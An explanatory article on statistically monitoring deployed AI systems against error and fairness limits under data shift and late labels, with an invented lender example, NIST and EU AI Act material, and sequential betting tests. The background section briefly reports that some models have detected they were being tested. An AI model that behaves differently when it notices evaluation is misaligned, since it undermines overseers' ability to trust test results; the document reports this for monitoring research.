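# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems for Constraint Violations When Data Shift and Labels Arrive Late

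## Background: deployment, labels and changing data

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring whether it still meets the requirements set by its operator or a regulator. A requirement may be a limit on the error rate, on the difference in how the system treats two groups, or on the share of unsafe outputs. Simply counting violations is usually not enough, because the kinds of cases the system handles change over time and the operator doesn't find out right away which answers were right.

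Much of the theory concerns predictive models. A predictive model is a function fitted to past records that takes the known facts about a case, called the inputs, and returns a prediction, often a probability. After release, a rule turns that prediction into a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or block a card payment. The label, or ground truth, is the true outcome against which people later judge the prediction, such as whether the borrower repaid or whether the payment was fraudulent. Predictions are needed because new cases, unlike past records, come without labels.

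Before release, developers test the model on labelled records kept out of training. This measures how well the model does on similar cases, but the cases it receives may change after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give three more reasons for caution in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, many AI systems give different answers to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being tested.

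Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a credit model on loans issued before 2010 and applied it, unchanged, to the loans of each year from 2010 to 2018. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer; guessing gives 0.5. The unchanged model averaged 0.61, while a model refitted every year on the three preceding years averaged 0.66. That gap may partly reflect the different amounts of data the two models learned from, rather than changes in the loans over time. The design also favours retraining, because a lender refitting in January on the previous year's loans would already have to know how December's loans turned out.

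*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a similar decline for a fraud detector, whose F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Retraining reduced the decline but did not stop it. Some of the decline may come from the metric itself, because F1 tends to fall when fraud is rarer, and the steepest drop came as fraud fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases.

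### The running example

The example throughout is an invented lender that makes one-year loans and approves every applicant whose predicted probability of default is below a cut-off. In a typical month, 2,000 people apply and the lender approves 1,000. A borrower may default at any time in the following twelve months, but the lender can confirm a loan as repaid only at month twelve, so default labels can arrive earlier than repayment labels. The lender never gets labels for rejected applicants.

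The lender must stay within two limits. At most 10% of approved loans may default, and the approval rates of two groups of applicants, A and B, may differ by at most 10 percentage points. At release the lender meets both. Of 1,000 approved loans, 80 (8%) default. The lender approves 540 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 460 of 1,000 from group B, a gap of 8 percentage points.

### Risk and calibration

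Risk is the expected loss of the system on the cases it meets. To compute it one first chooses a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on each combination of decision and outcome. With X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f(X) for what the system does, the risk is

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E stands for the average over the whole population from which the cases come. For the lender's first limit the population is approved loans, and the loss is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, so the risk is simply the probability that an approved loan defaults. A lender that cared about money more than about counts could set the loss to the sum left unpaid, and would get a different risk from the same loans.

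The 80 defaults in 1,000 loans give an estimate of the true risk. If that risk stays at 8%, chance alone will typically move the monthly count by eight or nine defaults in either direction.

Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the loans given a 10% chance of default do default. Calibration is separate from ranking. If a model predicts half the true probability for everyone, it still ranks applicants in the same order and has the same AUC, but a lender that approves everyone below a predicted 10% will lend to people whose true probability is close to 20%. If the predictions are calibrated, their average over approved loans equals the expected default rate of those loans, which the lender can compute on the day it makes them.

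### Three ways the data can change

Statisticians describe the cases arriving at a given time by a joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y, which factors in two ways: P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y). Definitions of the types of data shift usually specify which factor changes and which stays the same, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

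The lender's 1,000 approved loans illustrate them when split by a single input, the length of the borrower's credit history. Of the borrowers, 700 have a long history and default at 5%, while 300 have a short one and default at 15%. That makes 35 + 45 = 80 defaults.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose the lender advertises to students, and borrowers with short credit histories go from 30% to 60% of approved loans. Each group still defaults at the same rate, but the overall default rate rises to 11%.

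Prior shift is a change in P(Y), the share of each outcome, while P(X | Y) stays the same. In the lending example, a downturn lifts the default rate to 12%, but the mix of long and short histories stays the same among defaulters and among repayers. Bayes' rule then implies that the odds of default rise by the same factor for every borrower, here about 1.57. The probability of default rises from 5% to 7.6% for long-history borrowers and from 15% to 21.7% for short-history borrowers.

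Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. The strict definition also requires that P(X) stay the same. For example, suppose rents rise and borrowers with short credit histories, who have few savings, start to default at a rate of 25%. The mix of applicants is the same as before, and borrowers with long histories still repay at the same rate.

| Situation | Share with short history | Default rate, long history | Default rate, short history | Overall default rate |
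|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 30% | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| Covariate shift (students) | 60% | 5% | 15% | 11% |
| Prior shift (downturn) | 31% | 7.6% | 21.7% | 12% |
| Concept shift (rents) | 30% | 5% | 25% | 11% |

Prior shift also changes P(Y | X), which short definitions often leave out. But it multiplies the odds for every input by the same factor, so one correction fixes all the predictions. Concept shift in general can't be corrected this way. Terminology also varies across the literature. For example, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "prior probability shift" for a change in the model's predictions.

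It can be hard to tell which kind of shift has happened in real loan data. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on loans that the LendingClub platform issued in 2013 and applied them to its loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked the 2016 loans slightly better than the 2013 loans, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66, but their calibration worsened, with predicted and observed default rates differing by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. The researchers then shifted all the predicted log-odds by one constant, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, which reduced the error to between 0.5 and 3 points. Prior shift would produce this pattern. Models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs only 0.01 to 0.02 higher, which is evidence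 against a large concept shift.

Even so, Shoeibi and colleagues rightly decline to name a cause. The published data omit loans that were still running. If many 2016 loans were still running and most were later repaid, omitting them inflates that year's default rate, and part of the apparent rise is not real. The team also tested their checks by adding artificial changes to the relation between inputs and outcomes. Only the largest change, which altered 9.2% of the labels, produced a clear response, and only in one of the three model types, so a modest concept shift could have gone unnoticed. A lender also could not have applied the repair at the time, because it requires knowing the 2016 outcomes.

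### Two measures of fairness

The lender's second limit is a relaxed form of demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates. If a "positive" is an applicant who would repay, the condition is P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B). A lender could satisfy demographic parity but violate equal opportunity by choosing carefully among applicants from A and approving the same share of applicants from B at random, because applicants who would repay would then be approved less often in B than in A.

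The measures also differ in the data they need. Naveed and colleagues note that measures comparing outcomes between groups need no labels, while measures comparing performance do. The lender can compute its 8-point approval gap on the day of the decisions if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Equal opportunity also requires repayment data, which arrive later and cover only approved applicants. Suppose that after a year 500 of the 540 approved applicants from A have repaid, and 420 of the 460 from B. If each group contained 800 people who would have repaid, the true-positive rates are 62.5% and 52.5%, a gap of 10 points in favour of A. If group B contained only 600 such people, its rate is 70% and the gap is 7.5 points in favour of B. The lender cannot tell which figure is right, because that depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

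### The state of practice

The broadest recent account of how organisations monitor AI is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from federal agencies and about 200 external experts. It also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme and arrived at six kinds of monitoring. The last column of the table below applies them to the lender.

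| Kind of monitoring | NIST's question | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do at most 10% of approved loans default? |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Do decisions come back on time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Can loan officers make sense of a refusal? |
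| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can applicants game the form? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to rules and directives? | Is the approval gap within 10 points? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does a whole district lose access to credit? |

The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are "nascent". Participants said that they lacked trusted standards, often did not know what to measure, and had no settled baseline for identifying deviations. One pointed out that it was unclear how to respond to an anomaly. The report lists detecting drift and a lack of high-quality ground truth among the barriers specific to functionality. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the study, includes how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing among the open questions.

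This is evidence about what practitioners feel they are missing. NIST did not test any monitoring methods, and it focused mainly on generative AI, though it considers the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

Two literature reviews from 2025 cover systems more like the lender's. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, leaving out language models. Of these, 100 were academic and the rest were sources such as tool documentation and company websites. The most commonly monitored aspects were model performance, data drift (a change in the inputs) and anomalies. Fairness made up about 3% of the stated goals. Nearly half of the studies used no labels. A common label-free technique compares an input's current distribution with its earlier one, for instance using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This can flag changes that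 don't harm the model's performance. Only about 13% of the studies involved research in industrial settings, and almost a quarter proposed a solution without evaluating it beyond a small example or an argument.

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies that use information from outside the model, such as marketing calendars or error logs from the data pipeline, so their sample does not represent the whole field. They nevertheless conclude that most approaches look only at inputs, predictions and available labels. Their account of daily practice relies on earlier interviews and case studies, in which engineers write alert rules based on their own judgement, record them in chat threads or private notes, and then get so many alarms that they tire of them. One such rule raises an alert when the fraction of premium accounts changes by more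 than ten percent. If the lender's engineer wrote a similar rule for changes of more than ten points in the share of short-history borrowers, it would flag the students but miss the downturn and the rents, although each of the three pushes defaults past the 10% limit.

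## What counts as a constraint violation

Before anyone can monitor a rule such as "at most 10% of approved loans may default", someone has to decide which loans to count and how much evidence is needed to establish a violation. Otherwise, two people could look at the same lender's records and disagree about whether it has broken the rule. One might count only last month's loans, while the other counts all loans since the system's release. They might also disagree about whether 103 defaults in 1,000 loans are enough evidence of a violation.

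### From a rule to a testable statement

A monitor needs a statement that is either true or false at each moment. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write it as follows. At time t, cases come from a distribution P_t, which may differ from the distribution at release. Each case produces a loss z_t between 0 and 1, and the risk at time t is the expected loss under P_t:

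R_t = E[z_t].

The constraint requires R_t ≤ ε at every time t, so a violation occurs whenever R_t > ε. The user chooses the limit ε (epsilon) and the tolerated false alarm rate δ (delta). This definition applies however P_t changes, whether suddenly or gradually, and whether the change affects the inputs, the outcomes or both.

The loss function determines what is measured, such as the number of defaults or the amount of unpaid money. Fairness constraints compare two rates, so the form of the comparison matters too. The lender approves 54% of group A and 46% of group B, a difference of 8 percentage points and a ratio of 0.85. If it became stricter and approved 20% of A and 12% of B, the difference would still be 8 points, but the ratio would fall to 0.6. This change might well violate a limit on the ratio without affecting compliance with a limit on the difference.

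Whether a constraint is violated depends just as much on the population it covers. At release, the default rate is 8% over all approved loans but 15% among borrowers with short credit histories. The system therefore meets a 10% limit on all loans but already violates a 10% limit on each type of borrower.

The window is the period over which the risk is averaged. Suppose default risk is 8% for loans made each month from January to November and 14% for loans made in December, with the same number of loans each month. The average for the year is 8.5%. A limit between 8.5% and 14% is violated in December if it applies to each month's loans, but met if it applies to the whole year's. Short windows reveal brief problems but contain fewer cases, so chance affects the counts more.

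Another choice is whether the rule concerns what happened or the probability behind it. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate the difference with a sequence of coin tosses in which the coin may change from toss to toss. The quantity of interest can be the share of heads so far, the average bias of the coins so far, or the bias of the current coin. An observer can compute the share of heads exactly but has to estimate the biases, which are hidden.

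A month with 101 defaults in 1,000 loans breaks a 10% limit on the lender's observed default rate, but not necessarily a 10% limit on its risk. A lender whose true risk is exactly 10% meets the limit on risk, yet it would see more than 100 defaults in nearly half of all months. The constraint R_t ≤ ε limits risk, and the rest of the discussion follows that reading.

This is why the statement needs a tolerated false alarm rate. Suppose the lender raised an alarm whenever a month's loans produced more than 100 defaults. If the true risk stayed at 8%, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1% for any one month but about 11% over a year. Timans and colleagues define δ as an upper limit on the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any point in its life if the risk never exceeds ε. A lower δ means fewer needless interventions, such as refusing loans that would have been repaid, but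 the monitor needs more evidence before it reacts to a real violation.

The guarantee also applies to each statement separately. Timans and colleagues test many possible decision thresholds in parallel and note that δ limits the chance of a false alarm over time for each threshold, but not across all of them together. Likewise, a lender that monitors two limits with δ = 5% each may have up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

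The lender could complete its two rules like this:

| Part of the statement | Default limit | Approval-gap limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability of default within twelve months | Difference between approval probabilities |
| Limit | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| Population | All approved loans | All applicants in groups A and B |
| Window | Loans made in one month | Applications decided in one month |
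| Tolerated false alarm rate | 5% over the model's life | 5% over the model's life |

### Risk now and risk so far

Instantaneous risk is the risk on the data arriving now, and running risk is its average since deployment. The two can differ for a long time after a change.

Suppose a system makes errors on 5% of its first 900 cases, after which its error rate jumps to 20%. The limit is 10%. After 100 further cases the expected number of errors is 45 + 20 = 65 in 1,000 cases, so the running risk is 6.5%. It reaches 10% only after 450 further cases, when there have been 45 + 90 = 135 errors in 1,350 cases. In general, if the first n cases had risk r₀ and later cases have risk r₁, the running risk reaches ε after

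n(ε − r₀) / (r₁ − ε)

further cases. The delay is proportional to n, so a system with 9,000 good cases behind it could run at a 20% error rate for 4,500 cases before its running risk passed the limit. As Cano and colleagues note, the case at time t can move a running average by at most 1/t.

The running risk is also slow to reflect a repair. In the table below, an engineer repairs the system after 1,800 cases and the error rate returns to 5%, but the running risk takes another 900 cases to fall to the limit. An average over the last 200 cases, a common compromise, follows both the rise and the fall in the error rate much sooner.

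| Cases so far | Risk now | Running risk | Average over last 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (just before the change) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| 1,350 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 1,800 (just before the repair) | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 2,700 | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Running risk suits cases where harm adds up and good periods can make up for bad ones, as with a lender's total losses. It is a poor choice when each new person is owed a certain standard, because a borrower or patient today gains nothing from the system's good record last year. Timans and colleagues test the instantaneous risk. They also discuss an earlier method, rolling risk control, which adjusts a system so that its running average approaches the limit in the long run. Its guarantee allows long stretches of high risk as long as better stretches offset them.

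Running averages are also unstable at the start, when a few cases can swing them widely. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) therefore adds a burn-in time, a number of early decisions to which the limit does not apply. In the paper's example, two companies bid equally for advertising space, and each should receive half of the ads, give or take 10 percentage points. If a fair coin picks each ad, the share falls outside that range about 34% of the time after ten ads and about 3.5% of the time after a hundred, so without a burn-in a fair process would often break the rule early on.

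Their full target has two ranges, one that the running average must stay within after the burn-in and a narrower one for the value it approaches in the long run. Only the first can be broken at a definite moment. A long-run average can't be tested from a finite record without further assumptions, because the process may change later. In the 2025 paper, Cano and colleagues prove this using a coin that lands tails until some unknown toss and heads from then on. If every toss so far has been tails, the long-run share of heads could still be 0 or 1, depending on whether the switch ever comes.

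### Fixed and relative limits

The lender's 10% is a fixed limit. A relative limit would set the permitted risk based on R₀, the risk at release, for instance R_t ≤ R₀ + 2 percentage points. Since 8% of loans defaulted at release, both limits appear to be 10%.

They are not quite the same, because R₀ is only an estimate. Eighty defaults in 1,000 loans are compatible with true risks from about 6.3% to 9.7% (a 95% interval), so the relative limit could be from 8.3% to 11.7%. A monitor that treats it as exactly 10% may raise too many alarms or too few.

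Relative limits also allow higher default rates in systems that start badly. With a margin of 2 points, a model released with a 3% default rate is in violation at 6%, while one released at 12% may rise to 14%. If each retrained version gets its own baseline, three versions in a row could each add 2 points, raising the default rate from 8% to 14% without a violation.

A relative limit can still be useful when nobody knows what absolute level is acceptable, and comparing a system with a baseline under the same conditions can help explain a violation. Suppose the lender keeps scoring applicants with its previous model. In a downturn, defaults would probably rise among the loans that either model would approve, which would suggest that the cause is the economy rather than a fault in the new model. But the lender would still lose money and exceed the fixed limit.

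### Rules that a single event breaks

Some constraints allow no violations. If a lender must never approve a loan for a child, the first such approval is a violation. Establishing that it happened is enough, without estimating a probability.

When a constraint forbids an event outright, one confirmed occurrence proves a violation, but no number of clean cases proves that the event cannot happen. After 1,000 loans without a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, based on the usual 95% upper bound of 3/n for n cases without an event.

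Rules of this kind also become harder to satisfy as a service grows. Suppose a taxi service has a one-in-a-million chance per ride of some forbidden manoeuvre. It would break the rule about once every two weeks at 500,000 rides a week, but only about once every four years at 5,000 rides a week. A rate limit treats equally safe services alike whatever their size, which is fairer to larger ones but allows the event to keep happening.

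Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced both kinds of standard in November 2026. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports that on November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing.

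In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse.

Both accounts can be true because they cover different things. The department was concerned with how the cars behave at closures and police stops on freeways. Waymo compared injuries over all its driverless miles with a human benchmark, and its figures stop more than four months before the incidents. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so freeway driving may well be a small part of the total. If so, the average could look excellent even if the cars handled freeway construction zones badly.

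The ban was closer to a rule against repeated failure of the same kind than to a pure single-event rule, though the department's reasons, as Sataua reports them, include no number of permitted failures. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, after which Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The department acted in November because cars were still entering construction zones after those changes. The ban lasts until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to hazards such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

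Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another problem with the company's figures in an interview with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by versions no longer on the road. The 82% is a running average over 270 million miles, so even a large change in the latest version would take a long time to show up. This is a reason for caution about the figure, though it isn't evidence that recent versions are worse.

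### Fairness as arithmetic on event probabilities

Runtime verification means checking a running system against a formal specification, which is a requirement written precisely enough for a program to evaluate. Engineers traditionally used it for rules about the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Fairness rules concern probabilities, so checking them also requires statistics.

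Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, treat a lender as a source of events. An applicant from group A or B arrives, and the lender answers yes (Y) or no (N). Common measures of fairness then become short formulas:

- Demographic parity: P(Y | A) − P(Y | B)
- Disparate impact: P(Y | A) ÷ P(Y | B)

The monitor observes one long run of decisions. After each event, it updates its estimate of every probability in the formula, puts an interval around each estimate, and combines the intervals by arithmetic. For example, it finds the lowest possible value of A minus B by subtracting the top of B's interval from the bottom of A's.

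In one month, the lender approved 540 of 1,000 applicants from A and 460 of 1,000 from B. If applicants are independent of each other, the 97.5% intervals for the approval rates are about 50.5% to 57.5% for A and 42.5% to 49.5% for B. Together they give an interval of about 1 to 15 percentage points for the difference. Each group's interval has a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate, so the combined interval is wrong at most 5% of the time. It includes values on both sides of the 10-point limit, so one month of data is not enough to tell whether the lender complies. Sixteen months at the same approval rates would narrow the interval to about 6.2 to 9.8 points, which is within the limit.

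Those sixteen months must be alike, though. If the true gap is 8 points for sixteen months and then 14 points for four, the average over all twenty is 9.2 points. The monitor would report this average across two policies, even though the current one is well over the limit.

Monitors often have less data than the lender. An outside auditor may know each applicant's group and the decision, but not the credit score behind it. Henzinger and colleagues model this as a partially observed Markov chain. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The auditor sees only a label for each state, such as "applicant from A".

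Hidden states make it risky to generalise from one run. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, a long run shows about half heads. If they pick once and keep the coin, the average over all possible runs is still one half, but any single long run shows about 90% or 10% heads. An observer cannot recover the average from that run alone.

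To rule out such cases, the method assumes that the transition probabilities never change, that the chain can keep returning to every state, and that it isn't locked into a fixed cycle. It also assumes a stationary start, meaning the system already visits its states in their long-run proportions when monitoring begins. The method requires a known upper bound on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the chain's starting state has little effect on its current state.

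The mixing time, τ, directly affects how much data the monitor needs. For the probability of a single event, the interval extends either side of the estimate by

√(9τ · ln(2/δ) / 2t)

after t observations. A standard bound for independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the same expression without the factor 9τ. With 2,000 observations and δ = 5%, the independent version gives a margin of about 3 percentage points. A mixing time of only ten steps increases it to about 29.

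A changing deployment does not fit these assumptions well. When the lender advertises to students, the probabilities of different kinds of applicant change, which breaks the first assumption. One could treat the advertising campaign, or the state of the economy, as another hidden state in a larger chain whose probabilities stay fixed, but the mixing time must then cover how long it takes before past conditions stop affecting the economy. If that is five years, and each of the lender's 24,000 yearly applications counts as one observation, τ is 120,000. A margin of 5 percentage points would then require about 800 million applications, or some 33,000 years of lending.

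The assumption that the system starts in its stationary distribution is also least plausible just after a model is released or retrained, when monitoring matters most. Henzinger and colleagues argue that the assumption holds for systems that have been running for a long time, but a retrained model may never return to its earlier behaviour. The bound on mixing time has to come from outside knowledge because the transition probabilities are unknown. If the bound is set too low, the intervals will be too narrow.

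*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) combines the earlier methods and shows that a monitor that can observe every state requires far fewer assumptions and gives more accurate estimates. The transition probabilities must still stay the same, which is what "static" refers to. The paper also distinguishes intervals that are right with high probability at any one chosen time from intervals that are right with high probability at all times simultaneously. The second kind is wider, but it is the appropriate kind for someone who checks the monitor every day and acts the first time the interval lies beyond the limit.

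### What the law leaves open

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it is relevant to lenders operating there. Its main monitoring duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements.

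The article sets no window for "continuous", so although the word might suggest instantaneous risk, a provider could read it as a monthly check or a yearly average. The requirements also contain no numbers for accuracy. *Article 15* on the AI Act Service Desk says that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and that its instructions must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used. This comes close to a limit relative to release, with the declared level as the baseline. But the Act does not say how far performance may fall before it stops being consistent, and a cautious provider could declare a low level to leave itself room. *Article 9* on the AI Act Service Desk requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but it also gives no values.

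The original text of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of what they must include, by February 2, 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by September 2, 2027. According to a Council of the EU document, the change is meant to give providers more flexibility.

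The same amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

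ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not postpone Article 72, so the article has formally applied since August 2, 2026. It has little practical effect for now, since the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements to be checked do not yet apply. Systems already in use when those rules take effect will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Whether the lender's existing model is covered could therefore depend on whether a yearly refit counts as a significant change.

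US employment law has a more specific threshold. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, compare the rates at which employers select people from different groups. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines do not govern loans, but the lender's approval rates can illustrate the test. The current ratio of 0.85 is above the 0.8 threshold, but the stricter policy's ratio of 0.6 is below it.

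The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on too few people. With ten applicants from each group and five selected from A, selecting four from B gives a ratio of 0.8 and selecting three gives 0.6, so a single decision determines whether the ratio meets the threshold. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, but they do not specify how long.

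## When the evidence justifies an alarm

The lender wants to know as soon as possible if its default risk has passed 10%, so it wants to check its records every day. But each check is another opportunity for bad luck to look like a violation, so the lender needs a rule that accounts for repeated checks. Suppose for now that it learns the outcome of each loan immediately, since late labels are a separate problem.

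### Why daily tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the lender runs it once, on a number of loans fixed in advance. The chance is much higher if the lender repeats the test every day on all loans so far and acts on the first significant result. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, described the same problem in medicine, where trial organisers often look at their results every few months. If two treatments work equally well, the chance that at least one test finds a "significant" difference grows with the number of tests:

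| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten tests on separate sets of data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would raise at least one 40% of the time. Ten tests on accumulating data are less likely to raise one, because each test reuses the data from the one before, but the probability still approaches certainty as testing continues. After n cases, the test allows the average to deviate by a margin proportional to 1/√n. The largest random deviations shrink slightly more slowly, so one eventually exceeds the margin.

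Pocock's remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, each test must use a level of 1.58% if five are planned, or 1.06% if ten are planned. When he reanalysed a lymphoma trial this way, the fifth and last comparison of two drug combinations was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. The method requires fixing the number of tests in advance, but a deployed system has no planned last test.

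One can instead divide the permitted error δ over an endless series of tests. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) simulates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, computing a lower bound on the probability of heads after every 25 tosses. When each test received half the error allowance of the one before, the bound never converged to the true probability. Its margin is about 12 percentage points after 100 tosses and still about 11 after 1,000, because the tests become stricter as fast as the data accumulate. The margin does shrink if the allowances decrease more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th test, but a bound based on betting was tighter at every sample size tested.

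### Betting against the constraint

In the betting approach, a hypothetical sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the risk is above the limit ε. The rules ensure that she can't expect to profit while the constraint holds, so if she becomes rich, that is evidence of a violation.

In the version that Timans and colleagues use, her wealth M starts at M₀ = 1. After each loss z_t, a number between 0 and 1, it becomes

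M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)).

The stake λ_t (lambda) determines how much she risks. She must choose it before seeing z_t, and it must be at least 0 and less than 1/ε so that her wealth cannot become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 1/δ.

If ε = δ = 0.1 and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, the alarm sounds when the sceptic's wealth reaches 10. With a stake of 2.22, each error triples her wealth and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.78. If the first six decisions are correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong and wrong, her wealth goes to 0.78, 0.60, 1.8, 1.4, 4.2 and 12.7, and the last error triggers the alarm. With one more correct decision before that error, her wealth would have reached only 9.9 and the alarm would not have sounded.

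If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so she can expect to break even. At an error rate of 8%, the average factor is 0.96, and she can expect to lose about 4% of her money on each case.

Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, guarantees that if the constraint always holds, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, take δ = 0.1 and suppose the sceptic had more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 units. If she stopped playing as soon as she got there, her expected final wealth would be more than 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, since the other outcomes leave her with at least zero. But she started with 1 unit in a game that offers no expected profit, so this is impossible.

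The argument requires only that, given everything observed so far, the expected loss on the next case is at most ε. The cases don't have to be independent or come from a stable distribution, so the lender's applicants can change in any way. The lender can also check the wealth after every loan without using up its error allowance.

An alarm is evidence that the risk exceeded ε at some point, though the risk may have fallen since. The absence of an alarm doesn't establish compliance. Establishing it requires a separate test whose null hypothesis is that the system violates the constraint.

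### How long detection takes

The sceptic gets rich fastest if her stake suits the true error rate p. For yes-or-no errors the best stake is (p − ε)/(ε(1 − ε)). Each error then multiplies her wealth by p/ε and each correct decision multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − ε), so the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

D = p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

per case. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true rate and the limit, a measure of how quickly data reveal the difference between the two. Her log wealth has to grow by ln(1/δ), so detection takes about ln(1/δ)/D cases. The true averages are somewhat higher, because her wealth usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

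| True error rate (limit 10%) | Cases to detect, δ = 10% | Cases to detect, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 19 |
| 20% | 52 | 67 |
| 15% | 188 | 245 |
| 12% | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| 11% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

For small violations, halving the excess over the limit roughly quadruples the time to an alarm. Tightening δ has a much smaller effect. Lowering it from 10% to 1% only doubles the time, because ln 100 is twice ln 10.

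The lender tolerates a 5% chance of a false alarm and makes 1,000 loans a month. If a downturn raises its default risk to 12%, the lender needs about six weeks of loans to detect the change. The influx of students and the rise in rents each bring the risk to 11%, which the lender needs five and a half months to detect. These figures assume the best possible stake and a violation that starts with the first loan.

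In practice nobody knows the true error rate p, and betting too much is worse than betting too little. If the sceptic uses the best stake for a 30% error rate but the true rate is 15%, her wealth shrinks on average and she may never raise an alarm, even though the limit is clearly violated. If she uses the best stake for 15% and the true rate is 30%, she still raises an alarm, but after about 28 cases instead of 15.

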